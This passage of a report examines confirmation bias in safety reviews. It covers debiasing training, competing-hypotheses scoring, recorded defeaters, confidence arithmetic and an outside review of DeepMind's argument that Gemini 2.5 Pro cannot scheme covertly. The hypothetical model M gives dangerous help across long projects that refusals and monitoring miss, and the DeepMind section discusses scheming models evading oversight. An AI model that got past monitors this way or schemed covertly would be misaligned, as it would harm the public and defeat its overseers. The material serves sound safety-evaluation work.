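Analysts and students both showed less confirmation bias after the training, and they improved by similar amounts. The analysts had been less biased than the students to begin with, even on subjects outside their work, which the researchers had not expected. But even after the training, the analysts gave the biased answer to more than a third of the questions.

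The study had no untrained control group, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the training. People may do better on a second set of puzzles because they have already done one. Half of each group took the two questionnaires in the opposite order, which rules out the explanation that the second was easier, but not the effect of practice. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes an experiment in which people who had watched a video unrelated to bias were less biased eight weeks later. Training games had a larger effect than this practice did, so practice may not explain all of the analysts' improvement.

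The analysts also took the second questionnaire right after a lecture about the mistakes it measured. The experiment doesn't show whether they would remember the lesson at work, or whether their next risk assessment would be more accurate.

Both groups believed they were less biased than the average person, and the strength of this belief was unrelated to how biased their answers were. An organisation therefore shouldn't let reviewers decide for themselves whether they need help.

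Participants learned to look for evidence that could prove a hypothesis wrong, which is closest to consider-the-opposite. Nobody in the study imagined a failure in advance or argued an assigned position, so the results have little bearing on pre-mortems or devil's advocacy.

### A surprise test based on the *Challenger* launch

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether people would use their training without being reminded of it. Their 290 participants, graduate students at the French business school HEC Paris, were each offered a session with a computer game in which players search for a missing neighbour, receive feedback on the biases they showed and practise avoiding them. During the term, the students also had to solve a version of the Carter Racing case in class, without warning and without being told that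 it was connected to the game. By then, 182 had played the game and 108 had not.

In the case, each student leads a motor racing team that must either race, at the risk of an expensive engine failure, or withdraw at a guaranteed cost. The story and the payoffs favour racing. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines failed, and another shows the temperatures of races without a failure. Neither graph is very informative alone, but together they show that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold on race day. A student who wants to race and stops at the first graph will miss this.

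Of the untrained students, 72.2% wrongly chose to race, compared with 58.8% of those trained with the game. That is about one better decision for every seven or eight students trained, and most of the trained students still chose to race.

The paper describes this result as a 29% reduction in the likelihood of choosing to race, and Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti (2024), in *Training to reduce cognitive bias may improve decision making after all*, repeat the figure. It doesn't fit the percentages, which give a reduction of 19%:

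(72.2 − 58.8) / 72.2 = 0.186

The journal's online abstract for *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* now gives 19% as well.

This experiment did have an untrained group, but students were grouped by when their sessions took place rather than at random. Better decision-makers might have signed up for earlier sessions, and the trained students did score higher on a short test of reflective thinking. The difference in how many chose to race remained when the researchers allowed for those scores and for grades. There was also a gap among the 50 students who played within a day of the case, where 50.0% of the trained and 85.7% of the untrained chose to race. With so few people, the true gap could be anywhere from about 6 to 54 percentage points.

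It is harder to tell whether the training improved the students' judgement or made them more cautious, because withdrawing was both the correct and the cautious choice. Sellier and her co-authors found that trained students were less confident in their decisions, but this did not explain the training's effect. Everyone judged the same case, as in the influenza and password trials. A second case in which the data favoured racing would have distinguished better judgement from caution more directly.

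In their written reasons, students who had played the game gave fewer arguments for racing (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it (1.23, compared with 1.08). Consider-the-opposite is supposed to work by bringing contrary reasons to mind, so the game may instead have worked by discouraging students from looking for more reasons to support the option they liked. The students may also have chosen first and then written reasons to match.

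Korteling and colleagues suspect that the game taught a limited "trick", looking for contrary evidence when someone presents a hypothesis to test, and did not change the broader habit of favouring one's own beliefs. The trick might still be useful to a safety reviewer, since a safety case gives her a list of claims to test. It is harder to answer their wider criticism that there is not enough evidence to show that such training substantially improves real-life decisions. They found only 12 studies that followed people for at least two weeks after training, and only the study of this game tested whether the benefit carried over to a realistic task of a different kind.

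Sellier and her colleagues accept that other researchers need to replicate the result. The study of national risk analysts does not count as a replication, because it used Carter Racing to teach people about bias, not to test them.

### The average effect of training

Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials of debiasing training in education, with 10,941 participants. In the 41 studies whose results could be combined, training made biased answers less likely, with an average effect of g = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39).

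The statistic g expresses the difference between two groups relative to how much individuals differ from each other:

g = (average score with training − average score without) / standard deviation

Here a higher score means less bias, and the calculation includes a small correction for sample size. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, an effect of 0.26 would be about 4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student does better than about 60% of untrained students, compared with 50% if training had no effect. The confidence interval for that percentage runs from about 56% to 65%.

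If the trials are sound, the benefit is real but small. Swaryandini and her co-authors rated every study as having an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning flaws in the design or reporting that could distort the result. They also found some risk that unsuccessful trials had gone unpublished, which would mean the true effect is smaller. They could not say whether students would reason better outside the classroom.

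Some kinds of training may do much better than the average. According to the University of Queensland (2025), the review found that training students on a range of biases helped most. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases (2026)* reports that a college class had effects above 0.80, which were still present at least 16 months after it ended. By the same conversion, the average student who took the class would do better than almost 80% of those who did not. But a college class takes far more time than a 40-minute session, and its students were not professional risk analysts either.

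### Scoring evidence against rival explanations

Intelligence agencies have tried to build the correction into analysts' work. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq, a 2004 US law required intelligence analysts to use structured techniques. One of the best known is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the intelligence officer Richards Heuer developed. Analysts list the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then score how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).

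A table for model M might look like this, with invented evidence and scores:

| Evidence | M refuses all dangerous requests | M refuses only short ones |
|---|---|---|
| M refused every short test task | 2 | 2 |
| M gave dangerous help in one long project | −2 | 1 |
| M answers harmless questions well | 0 | 0 |

The short tests fit both explanations equally well, so they are less reassuring than they first appear. Under ACH, the reviewer sets such evidence aside and concentrates on the long project, which helps distinguish between the two explanations. The method thus resembles consider-the-opposite, but it is more elaborate and can include several alternatives. It prompts people during the task, though they usually need some training to use it.

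The scoring in ACH has a serious flaw. To correct for people's attachment to supporting evidence, it ignores that evidence. Analysts add up only the negative scores and prefer the explanation whose total is closest to zero. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, give the example of one explanation that scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another that scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH ranks the second as more likely, although almost nothing supports it.

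Mandel and his co-authors randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, either to train in ACH and use it or to work without it. The analysts read about a man from a fictional region with four tribes. They learned each tribe's size and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. They then estimated the probability that the man belonged to each one. The correct answers were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, assuming that the characteristics were independent within each tribe.

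Analysts who used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) missed the correct probabilities by 26 percentage points on average, and those who did not use it missed by 21. Random guesses would have missed by 33. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that ACH helped. Both groups gave probabilities that added up to far more than 100%, averaging 177% with ACH and 154% without.

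ACH did help analysts recognise which evidence was useful. Their ratings of each characteristic had a correlation of 0.68 with its real value for identifying the tribe, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But the ACH users who rated the evidence best were not noticeably more accurate. Koriat's volunteers similarly wrote down good contrary reasons but failed to use them in judging their confidence. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, looked further into the same experiment and found that analysts using ACH were less likely to take the sizes of the tribes into account. A safety reviewer could likewise fill in a careful table about M and forget to ask how often similar models have turned out to be unsafe.

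The experiment is a weaker test of considering alternatives in general, because the researchers also asked the analysts without ACH to weigh all the hypotheses and explain why they had rejected the others. The full procedure did no better than this simple prompt, but it might still do better than no prompt. The analysts also had no prior belief to defend, so there was less confirmation bias to correct than in a review by people who hope to release M.

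According to Mandel and his colleagues, a 2008 experiment by Paul Lehner and others found that ACH reduced confirmation bias in people who were not analysts but had no effect on analysts. The sample was small, so the result does not prove that professionals cannot benefit, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying findings from volunteers to them.

Safety cases pose a further difficulty because their items of evidence often depend on each other. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, note that scoring evidence one item at a time discourages analysts from considering these dependencies. If the testers of M wrote all their tasks from the same list of threats, ten good results could all rest on the same mistake, but ACH would list them in ten separate rows.

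Simple arithmetic helped the analysts more than the method did. Suppose someone gives four explanations probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 120%. Subtracting 5 points from each brings the total to 100%. When Mandel and his co-authors corrected the analysts' answers this way, the average error fell from 23 points to 15, and averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9. Averaging the answers of just two or three analysts gave most of the benefit of averaging. Much of that benefit came from cancelling random errors, since averaging random guesses reduced their error by a similar amount. But averaging the analysts' answers also put the four tribes in a more accurate order, which averaging random guesses could not do.

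### Feedback and training that goes too far

Experience does not always make professionals well calibrated. A 2025 report by the Behavioural Insights Team, a behavioural science consultancy, compares doctors with weather forecasters. In a study of more than 1,500 diagnoses, doctors who were 80% sure that a patient had pneumonia were right only about 20% of the time. When American forecasters gave an 80% chance of rain, it rained about 80% of the time. The forecasters learned within hours whether they had been right, while the doctors often waited much longer.

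Safety reviewers are worse off than the doctors because they may never find out whether a claim about a rare catastrophe was true. Training can give them some of the missing feedback through questions with known answers. In a geopolitical forecasting tournament that the Behavioural Insights Team describes, one hour of training halved overconfidence, and the effect lasted into the following year.

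The same kind of training can also overcorrect. In a 2024 study by Megan Kelly and David Mandel, calibration training helped overconfident intelligence analysts with estimation tasks, but it made underconfident analysts less confident still on some tasks. Mandel and Alan Barnes also found underconfidence in intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts in 2014, and making the analysts' probabilities more extreme removed much of the error.

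The developer should therefore test M's reviewers before training them to doubt themselves. The test should use claims the developer can already check, such as how earlier models performed in trials whose results the reviewers haven't seen. Only reviewers who prove overconfident need the training.

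## Recording objections in a safety case and answering them

Besides training reviewers, a developer can write the safety case so that it gives reasons to doubt the system alongside reasons to trust it, and require someone to answer each doubt. Without that requirement, an objection can go unanswered for years, as the Nimrod airworthiness team's did.

### Leveson's criticism and the replies

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), Nancy Leveson objects to the purpose of safety cases, arguing that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Engineers already try to build safe systems and to satisfy themselves that they have succeeded, so she thinks a safety case with the same aim adds little. She argues that safety analysts should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

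She also worries that the regulator may adopt the developer's way of thinking while reading its argument, and her remedy is a required process. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, she wrote that such a process leaves no room for confirmation bias, because nobody chooses which information to give the regulator. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* makes a related criticism, describing a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to achieve it.

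Other engineers on the mailing list disagreed. Ladkin (2014) asked why, if the bias was such a big problem, it did not badly affect the people who certify civil aircraft. In a related discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a contributor reframed the dispute as a testable question: are people more likely to conclude wrongly that a system is safe when they argue for it in a safety case than when they carry out required measures and tick them off? Nobody in the discussion had figures. One participant reported that assessors he respected worked the same way under both arrangements, but people rarely notice their own confirmation bias, so such impressions are weak evidence.

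Frontier AI developers could not simply adopt Leveson's remedy because, as Feakins and colleagues point out, the field lacks the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. A required process is also limited by what its writers knew, and that knowledge can quickly become outdated as AI models change.

Supporters of safety cases concede part of her argument. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the risk of confirmation bias credible, though they reject some other criticisms as based on false premises, such as that developers only ever write a safety case at the end. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) also accepts the risk, and recommends that writers consider why the system may be unsafe as well as why it is safe. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to examine why a system may be unsafe within the safety case or in a separate analysis.

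Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, now name complacency and confirmation bias as the primary hazards in this kind of work (*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, 2024). Their method for building and challenging safety cases, Assurance 2.0, requires people to record objections in the argument itself.

### Three kinds of defeater

Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater, meaning a recorded reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) gives each of the three targets its own name.

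| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Nimrod | Model M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Fuel couplings leak far more often than the safety case says | A user has already obtained dangerous help from M |
| Undermining | The evidence | The safety case lists a fire suppression system that the bay does not have | The testers marked some dangerous answers as harmless |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | A flawed fleet could also have flown for 30 years without this accident | M refused single questions, which does not show that it would refuse to help with a long project |

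Knowing the kind of objection helps the developer choose a response. If the testers marked answers wrongly, they can mark them again. If every task was a single question, the developer needs a different test, because marking the answers again or running a thousand more tasks of the same type would not answer the objection.

Undercutting defeaters are easy to miss because the step they attack often rests on an unwritten assumption. Assurance 2.0 therefore calls for a side-claim, a statement of what must be true for the step to work. M's safety case includes the side-claim that the test tasks are as hard as real use. A reviewer can challenge that claim directly, whereas without it she would see only that M had passed its tests and that the developer considered M safe.

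The names vary between authors. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), their earlier manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby use "undercutting" for evidence too weak to justify the confidence placed in a claim. They also compare defeaters to hazards, arguing that evaluators should search a safety case for whatever could make it wrong as systematically as engineers search a design for whatever could cause an accident.

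### Building confidence by removing doubts

In eliminative argumentation, safety case writers state a claim, list the reasons it could be wrong, called defeaters, and gather evidence to eliminate them one at a time. Each answer can have defeaters of its own, so the writers repeat the process until they reach points that need no further argument. Confidence in the claim grows as they eliminate defeaters. In the version Bloomfield and Rushby describe, the writers can start from a negative claim, such as "M is unsafe", and try to refute it.

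*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether removing a defeater should only restore confidence to its earlier level or raise it higher. A simple calculation suggests that either can happen.

Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that M's test tasks are as hard as real use. Six percentage points of her doubt concern long projects, and the other four concern everything else. If a test completely rules out the problem with long projects, her confidence rises to 90/(100 − 6), or about 96%. A second reviewer has never thought about long projects and starts at 99.3%. Hearing the objection lowers her confidence to 90%, and the same test brings it back to 90/(100 − 9.3), or about 99.2%. The test raises only the first reviewer's confidence above its starting point, because she had already allowed for the problem.

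The second reviewer should perhaps end up less confident than she began, because overlooking one serious possibility suggests that she may have overlooked others. Eliminative argumentation cannot remove a doubt that nobody has recorded, and a team learns very little by refuting ten weak objections. Some of Koriat's volunteers wrote a "contrary" reason that only qualified the supporting one, and a developer's staff could easily write similar defeaters about their own model.

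Tests also seldom rule out a doubt completely. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), how to calculate confidence after answering a defeater is still a research topic, and in many situations engineers will simply judge that the doubt is no longer significant.

### Counter-cases in Assurance 2.0

A list of defeaters challenges a safety case at separate points, whereas a counter-case is a structured argument that the system is not safe enough, built to the same standard as the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend counter-cases to guard against confirmation bias and to let people with different values explain why they disagree.

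A counter-case for M might claim that public release would let a patient user obtain serious help with a chemical weapon. Three claims would support this: some users will spend weeks on a project, M helps when no single message looks dangerous, and the monitoring does not connect messages. Each needs evidence, just as the developer's claims do. If the author finds that she has no evidence for the second claim, she knows which test to request.

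Writing the counter-case also makes her connect objections that a list would keep separate, as the pre-mortem did with the weaknesses in M's tests and monitoring. Developing a full rival plan in dialectical inquiry has a similar benefit and takes about as long. The author of a counter-case can become as attached to her conclusion as the developer is to its own, so reviewers need to challenge both.

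Feakins and colleagues are wary of a similar idea, the "risk case". Some AI researchers have suggested that a regulator should review a risk case alongside the safety case, but Haddon-Cave meant his risk case to replace the safety case. Adding a second document could leave the safety case as one-sided as before. A developer can make this less likely by entering each point of the counter-case as a defeater in the safety case, where somebody must answer it.

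Assurance 2.0 also asks reviewers to compare how well the evidence fits the claim and its opposite. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby list is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio introduced earlier:

weight of evidence = log [P(E|C) / P(E|not-C)]

Here E is the evidence and C is the claim. The weight is zero when the evidence is equally probable whether or not the claim is true. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that M is safe, and M then passes the short tests from the earlier example, which a safe model was 1.4 times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. Her confidence rises only to about 93%. A developer could truthfully report that the reviewer was 93% confident after the tests, although she had almost all of that confidence before them.

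Until someone resolves an objection, or "defeater", the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the conclusion that the system is safe. In a finished case, the team has refuted each defeater or openly accepted it as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby want the result to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the judgement. This standard is demanding, but people apply it by trying to imagine such information, and confirmation bias limits what they imagine.

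### From a pre-mortem reason to a recorded outcome

In M's pre-mortem, a tester explained the imagined failure by writing that an attacker had worked for two months without asking for anything openly dangerous. To turn this reason from a list item into a defeater, the team must record which claim it challenges, who will investigate it, what result would confirm it and what the investigation found.

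In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for recording defeaters, or objections to a safety case. They surveyed 46 papers, found that engineers record defeaters inconsistently, and drew up 16 criteria for a good record. These include how someone found the defeater, the system version it concerns, the contributors' expertise, the reasoning behind it, the limits of any remedy, the remaining risk and what should prompt another look.

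The form should also name an owner. Feakins and colleagues describe how older industries track dangers in a hazard log and use a linked system to assign the work of reducing them. A separate "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk. A hypothetical record for M could combine these ideas.

| Entry | The tester's defeater |
|---|---|
| Objection | M helps with a dangerous project when no single message looks dangerous |
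| Claims attacked | The test tasks are as hard as real use; monitoring catches the misuse that refusals let through |
| Source | A tester's reason in the pre-mortem for the current version of M |
| Owner | The head of testing |
| Test | Forty long projects, each with a dangerous step hidden among ordinary ones |
| Result that confirms it | Dangerous help that the monitoring misses in any project |
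| Outcome | Confirmed: M helped in three projects, and the monitoring caught one |
| Remedy | Monitoring now follows whole conversations |
| Repeat test | Forty new projects, with no dangerous help missed |
| Remaining doubt | The true failure rate could still be several per cent |
| Reopen if | M gains a longer memory or new tools |

Before running the test, the team should write down which result would confirm the objection. Otherwise, someone who hopes to release M can decide afterward that three failures in forty is roughly what everybody expected. It also helps to require both the objection's owner and the tester who raised it to agree that the test was fair.

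The repeat test found no failures in forty projects, but this does not rule out a failure rate of several percent. If dangerous help slipped past the monitoring in 7% of such projects, a test of forty would still find no failures about 5% of the time (0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05). The head of testing can reduce this doubt by running more projects but cannot remove it, so the record should go to whoever has the authority to accept the remaining risk.

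Objections that turn out to be wrong are also worth keeping. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest leaving refuted defeaters in the safety case, hidden unless a reader wants to see them, because a later evaluator may have the same doubt and can see how the team answered it. Keeping them also lets outsiders check whether the developer rejected them for good reasons.

### Searching for defeaters and deciding which to tackle first

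Barrett and colleagues tried out Assurance 2.0 on an existing template for arguing that an AI model could not cause unacceptable harm through cyberattacks. They assume that the people who write a safety case will reason towards the answer they want, and they give other people the opposite goal. Their search has a preparatory step and three rounds:

1. The organisation first assembles a team with varied backgrounds, including safety engineers and experts in cybersecurity and AI.
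2. The team attacks its own argument in regular sessions, using pre-mortems, checklists and automatic searches by language models.
3. Experts from the same organisation who did not work on the safety case look for further defeaters.
4. Outside reviewers do the same.

After each round of criticism, the writers revise the safety case. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, in which the two lawyers' biases roughly cancel out. Research on assigned dissent gives some reason to doubt that one side's bias will offset the other's, since people who faced a devil's advocate in Nemeth's experiment came up with more support for their original view. In a release decision, the developer also usually chooses who judges the arguments.

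Their pre-mortem question, "If our safety case failed, what would be the most likely reason why?", also has two problems that Klein's version avoids. The word "if" leaves the failure uncertain, and people in the experiment by Mitchell and her colleagues gave more specific explanations when the outcome was certain. Asking for the single most likely reason may also exclude the rare events that matter most in a safety case.

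The checklist covers faulty reasoning, uncertainty about the future, gaps in coverage and cognitive biases. One entry is a check for circular reasoning, such as citing a test whose designers assumed that AI systems lacked the ability in question. Another is a check for whether a key word such as "uplift", meaning the extra help a model gives an attacker, has a stricter meaning at the top of the argument than lower down. To counter confirmation bias, a team that chose an unusually difficult test task might replace it with an easier one, because a model that fails a very hard task may still be able to do harm.

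Barrett and colleagues support outside review with the example of a missile defence system in which external reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. This single case does not show how often outside reviewers find or miss such flaws.

A thorough search will produce more objections than a team can investigate at once. Barrett and colleagues would start with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, then those that would require the largest changes to the system or the safety case. For the rest they propose a score:

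priority = (w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort)

The probability is the chance that the objection proves correct, the impact is how much refuting it would raise the calculated confidence in the whole case, and the effort is the work needed to settle it. All three run from 0 to 1, and the team chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. In the example, one objection is that new kinds of cyberattack have gone undetected for weeks, and another is that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. With invented inputs and all weights set to 1, the first scores (0.75 + 0.08)/0.6, or 1.38, and the second scores (0.65 + 0.03)/0.8, or 0.85, so the team would investigate undetected attacks first.

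Because the formula adds probability and impact, a likely but trivial objection can outrank a serious one. Suppose two objections to M each need an effort of 0.5. The trivial one has a probability of 0.9 and an impact of 0.01, so it scores 1.82. The serious one has 0.3 for both, so it scores only 1.20. If the team multiplied probability by impact instead, the serious objection would score ten times as high as the trivial one. Barrett and colleagues advise testing how sensitive the ranking is to the weights, but multiplying seems a better starting point.

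### How one objection affects seven claims

To see how doubts add up, Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of the cyber safety case, the claim that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three claims backed by evidence support this: detection takes at most one day, revising the safety case takes five, and shutting down the model takes one. Four side-claims must also hold, including that there is no delay between the steps.

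That makes seven items, which Barrett and colleagues multiply together as in the earlier calculation for M. For equal confidence p in each item, a target of 95% requires

p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993

Reviewers would need to be 99.3% sure of every item to be 95% sure of one part of a much larger argument. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify that much confidence in, for example, a forecast of whether executives would shut down a profitable model.

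M's safety case also rests on seven claims. Suppose a reviewer gives each one 99.3%. She then hears the tester's objection and lowers her confidence in the claim about test difficulty to 90%:

- before the objection: 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95
- after the objection: 0.993⁶ × 0.90 ≈ 0.86

One objection to one claim has raised her doubt about the whole case from about 5% to about 14%. More evidence for the other six claims could not bring it back down to 5%, because even if she were certain of all six, her doubt about the whole case would be at least 10%.

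The calculation assumes that the claims are independent, but real claims share causes. In the cyber example, the same budget and team may support detection, revision and shutdown. Reviewers can check how much the assumption matters by working out the lowest and highest possible answers. The "sum of doubts" method in Assurance 2.0 gives the lowest by adding up the doubts about all the claims and subtracting the total from 100%. Barrett and colleagues list independence among the method's assumptions, but the method works without it, because the chance that at least one claim is false can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. The highest possible answer is the confidence in the least certain claim.

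| Safety case | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| M before the objection | 95.1% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| M after the objection | 85.8% | 86.3% | 90.0% |
| Cyber example, with invented confidence of 60% to 90% in each item | 0% | 17% | 60% |

For M, independence makes little difference to the total. In the weaker case, the answer could be almost anything up to 60%.

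The total also obscures the effect of claims failing together. Suppose the tester's objection lowers confidence in the monitoring to 90% as well. Treating the two claims as independent gives 78% confidence in the whole case. If both depend entirely on the same assumption, so that they are true or false together, the figure is 87%, because the reviewer should count the shared doubt only once. As the pre-mortem example showed, this second arrangement is more dangerous, even though its figure is higher.

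### Why the percentages can mislead

The arithmetic is exact, but somebody has to choose the inputs. Of 19 practitioners interviewed in research that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 viewed putting numbers on confidence in safety cases negatively, one viewed it positively, and five had no clear opinion. Several doubted that a single figure could capture the quality of a piece of evidence. *Certus* (2025) describes a language that expresses confidence as a fuzzy set instead, so a reviewer can call a doubt "not very credible" without deciding whether that means 10% or 20%. This avoids false precision, but the reviewer's judgement still determines the result.

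Multiplying probabilities also penalises thorough work. The pre-mortem led M's team to add a claim about who may alter the safeguards after release. If reviewers are 99.3% sure of this eighth claim, confidence in the whole case falls from 95.2% to 94.5%. The danger existed before the team added the claim, so the earlier figure was too high. A developer judged only on the final percentage would have a reason to leave the claim out.

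Multiplying the claims' probabilities can also give too low a figure, because multiplication is only right if the argument needs every claim. If either of two independent lines of evidence could establish a claim, and each has a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 99%. Barrett and colleagues note that arguments with this structure might support higher confidence.

The 86% is the chance that all seven claims are true, which is easy to mistake for the chance that M is safe. If the test tasks were too easy, the argument for M's safety would fail, but M could still be harmless. The remaining 14% is therefore the chance that at least one claim is false, not the chance of a disaster.

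Even 95% confidence can be far too low when a claim concerns an extremely small risk. Suppose a safety case argues that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in ten million per year, as in the example from Buhl and colleagues, and reviewers are 95% sure that the argument is sound. If the risk would be one in a thousand per year were the argument wrong (an invented figure), the 5% chance that it is wrong contributes 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000 per year, which is 500 times the claimed limit.

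Bloomfield and Rushby put little trust in the figures as absolute values and recommend using them for comparisons, such as finding which doubt matters most. Barrett and colleagues reached the same conclusion after trying the method. For M, the useful result is that the claim about test difficulty now limits the whole case. A board learns much more if it sees the tester's objection and the plan for testing it alongside the "86%".

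### Whether reviewers find more real flaws

No published experiment appears to have tested whether defeaters, eliminative argumentation or counter-cases help reviewers find more real flaws in a safety case. Gohar and colleagues tried their cards on two example systems and left user studies for later. Barrett and colleagues worked through a hypothetical argument. They cite a review by Graydon and Holloway that found that people who propose ways of calculating confidence usually illustrate them with examples instead of testing them in controlled experiments or against historical cases.

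*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) comes closer, but its experiment tests whether the notation used to write an argument shapes that argument, not whether reviewers detect more errors. The gap extends beyond these methods. Habli and colleagues observe that researchers have not yet established whether most safety activities work or are worth the cost.

It is still reasonable to record defeaters, because an organisation cannot assign, test or audit an objection that exists only in somebody's memory. But this does not show that filling in the form improves the search for objections. Experiments with pre-mortems and devil's advocates offer some support for looking for problems deliberately, but their participants were not reviewing safety cases. The extra paperwork could do harm if it took time away from testing.

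Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by adapting the experiment suggested earlier for pre-mortems, which compares sound safety cases with flawed ones. They could randomly assign experienced reviewers to read the cases normally, record defeaters or write a counter-case, giving each group the same amount of time. The flaws should include false claims, unreliable evidence and bad inferences, because a method might help reviewers find one kind but not another. Since a reviewer who objects to everything will find every flaw, the researchers would need to count false alarms as well.

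## What outside reviewers found in AI safety arguments

A company cannot order its staff to disagree sincerely, but it can show its safety argument to outsiders. They have no product to release, and some may already doubt the argument's premises. They can still be biased, and they usually know less about the system than the people who built it, so the value of their dissent depends partly on what the company lets them see.

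Two sets of published reviews differ in how much information the reviewers could see. One team reviewed Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro almost entirely from public documents. METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, had access to confidential material when it reviewed risk reports by the AI company Anthropic.

### Six reviewers and four person-months

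*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six people, who each spent about one day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, but some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified the safety case's main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

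The review had six steps:

1. Everyone read about safety cases and Assurance 2.0, the method they were going to use.
2. Each person read DeepMind's argument alone and wrote down any doubts.
3. The team tried to establish which decision, system and users the safety case covered.
4. The team made its own analysis of how a model used inside the company could cause severe harm, starting with a group brainstorm.
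5. Two members each searched one branch of the argument for defeaters and then criticised the other's work. The team also looked for counter-examples, read the works DeepMind had cited and weighed the test results.
6. The team listed possible counter-cases and developed the three most promising.

Reading alone has the same purpose as the silent writing in Klein's pre-mortem. The reviewers did their own analysis of possible harm for a similar reason. Someone who starts from the developer's list of dangers may never think of one that isn't on it.

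As Leveson recommends, the reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They were somewhere between sincere dissenters and devil's advocates, because they chose their own objections but decided in advance which side to take. Their findings therefore deserve the most weight where a reader can check them against DeepMind's paper.

### Unclear terms and a premise based on analogy

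One of the most basic problems was that DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm". Elsewhere the company had written that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers replied that until society agrees, DeepMind has to state what scale of harm it means, because nobody can review a claim about an undefined property. They adopted their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

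The scope was also unclear. The safety case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or throughout Google, a company with about 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" included the tools and memory that people would use with it. They drew their own diagram of such a system, with eleven components, and concluded that DeepMind had tested only one of them, the language model.

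The claim also varied in strength and scope. The abstract called the model "almost certainly incapable" of the harm in question, whereas the diagram of the argument said it "could not" cause severe harm. The text discussed only harm from covert scheming, but the claim in the diagram had no such limit. A board member who looked only at the diagram could think the argument also ruled out harm from accidents and misuse.

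The argument rests on two claims. The first is that a model with unintended aims would need two abilities to cause severe harm. It would have to match the most skilled humans at acting covertly and have a basic awareness of its own situation. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If both claims are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it had unintended aims.

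This structure makes high confidence easier to reach. As a hypothetical example, if the tests give 90% confidence that the model lacks each ability, and the two judgements are independent, the chance that it lacks at least one is 99% (1 − 0.1²). The reviewers argued that a model with only one of the abilities might still cause severe harm, so DeepMind should have to show that it lacks both. The same test results would then give only 81% confidence (0.9²). Rejecting one premise in the first branch therefore raises the doubt from 1% to 19%.

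That premise partly depended on another, that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled the evidence for it "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper. They found only a short paragraph in which DeepMind said that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, and inferred that an AI model under comparable oversight would need the same skill. The reviewers called this an intuitive analogy. The analogy works only if oversight of employees really has been sufficient, if companies watch AI models as closely as people, and if models resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight. DeepMind itself listed objections that cast doubt on the last two conditions.

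DeepMind's safety case showed bias in how it used its sources. It cited two publications as expert consensus that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness, but did not mention that one of them also discusses failures that need no such awareness.

### Two accidents as counter-examples

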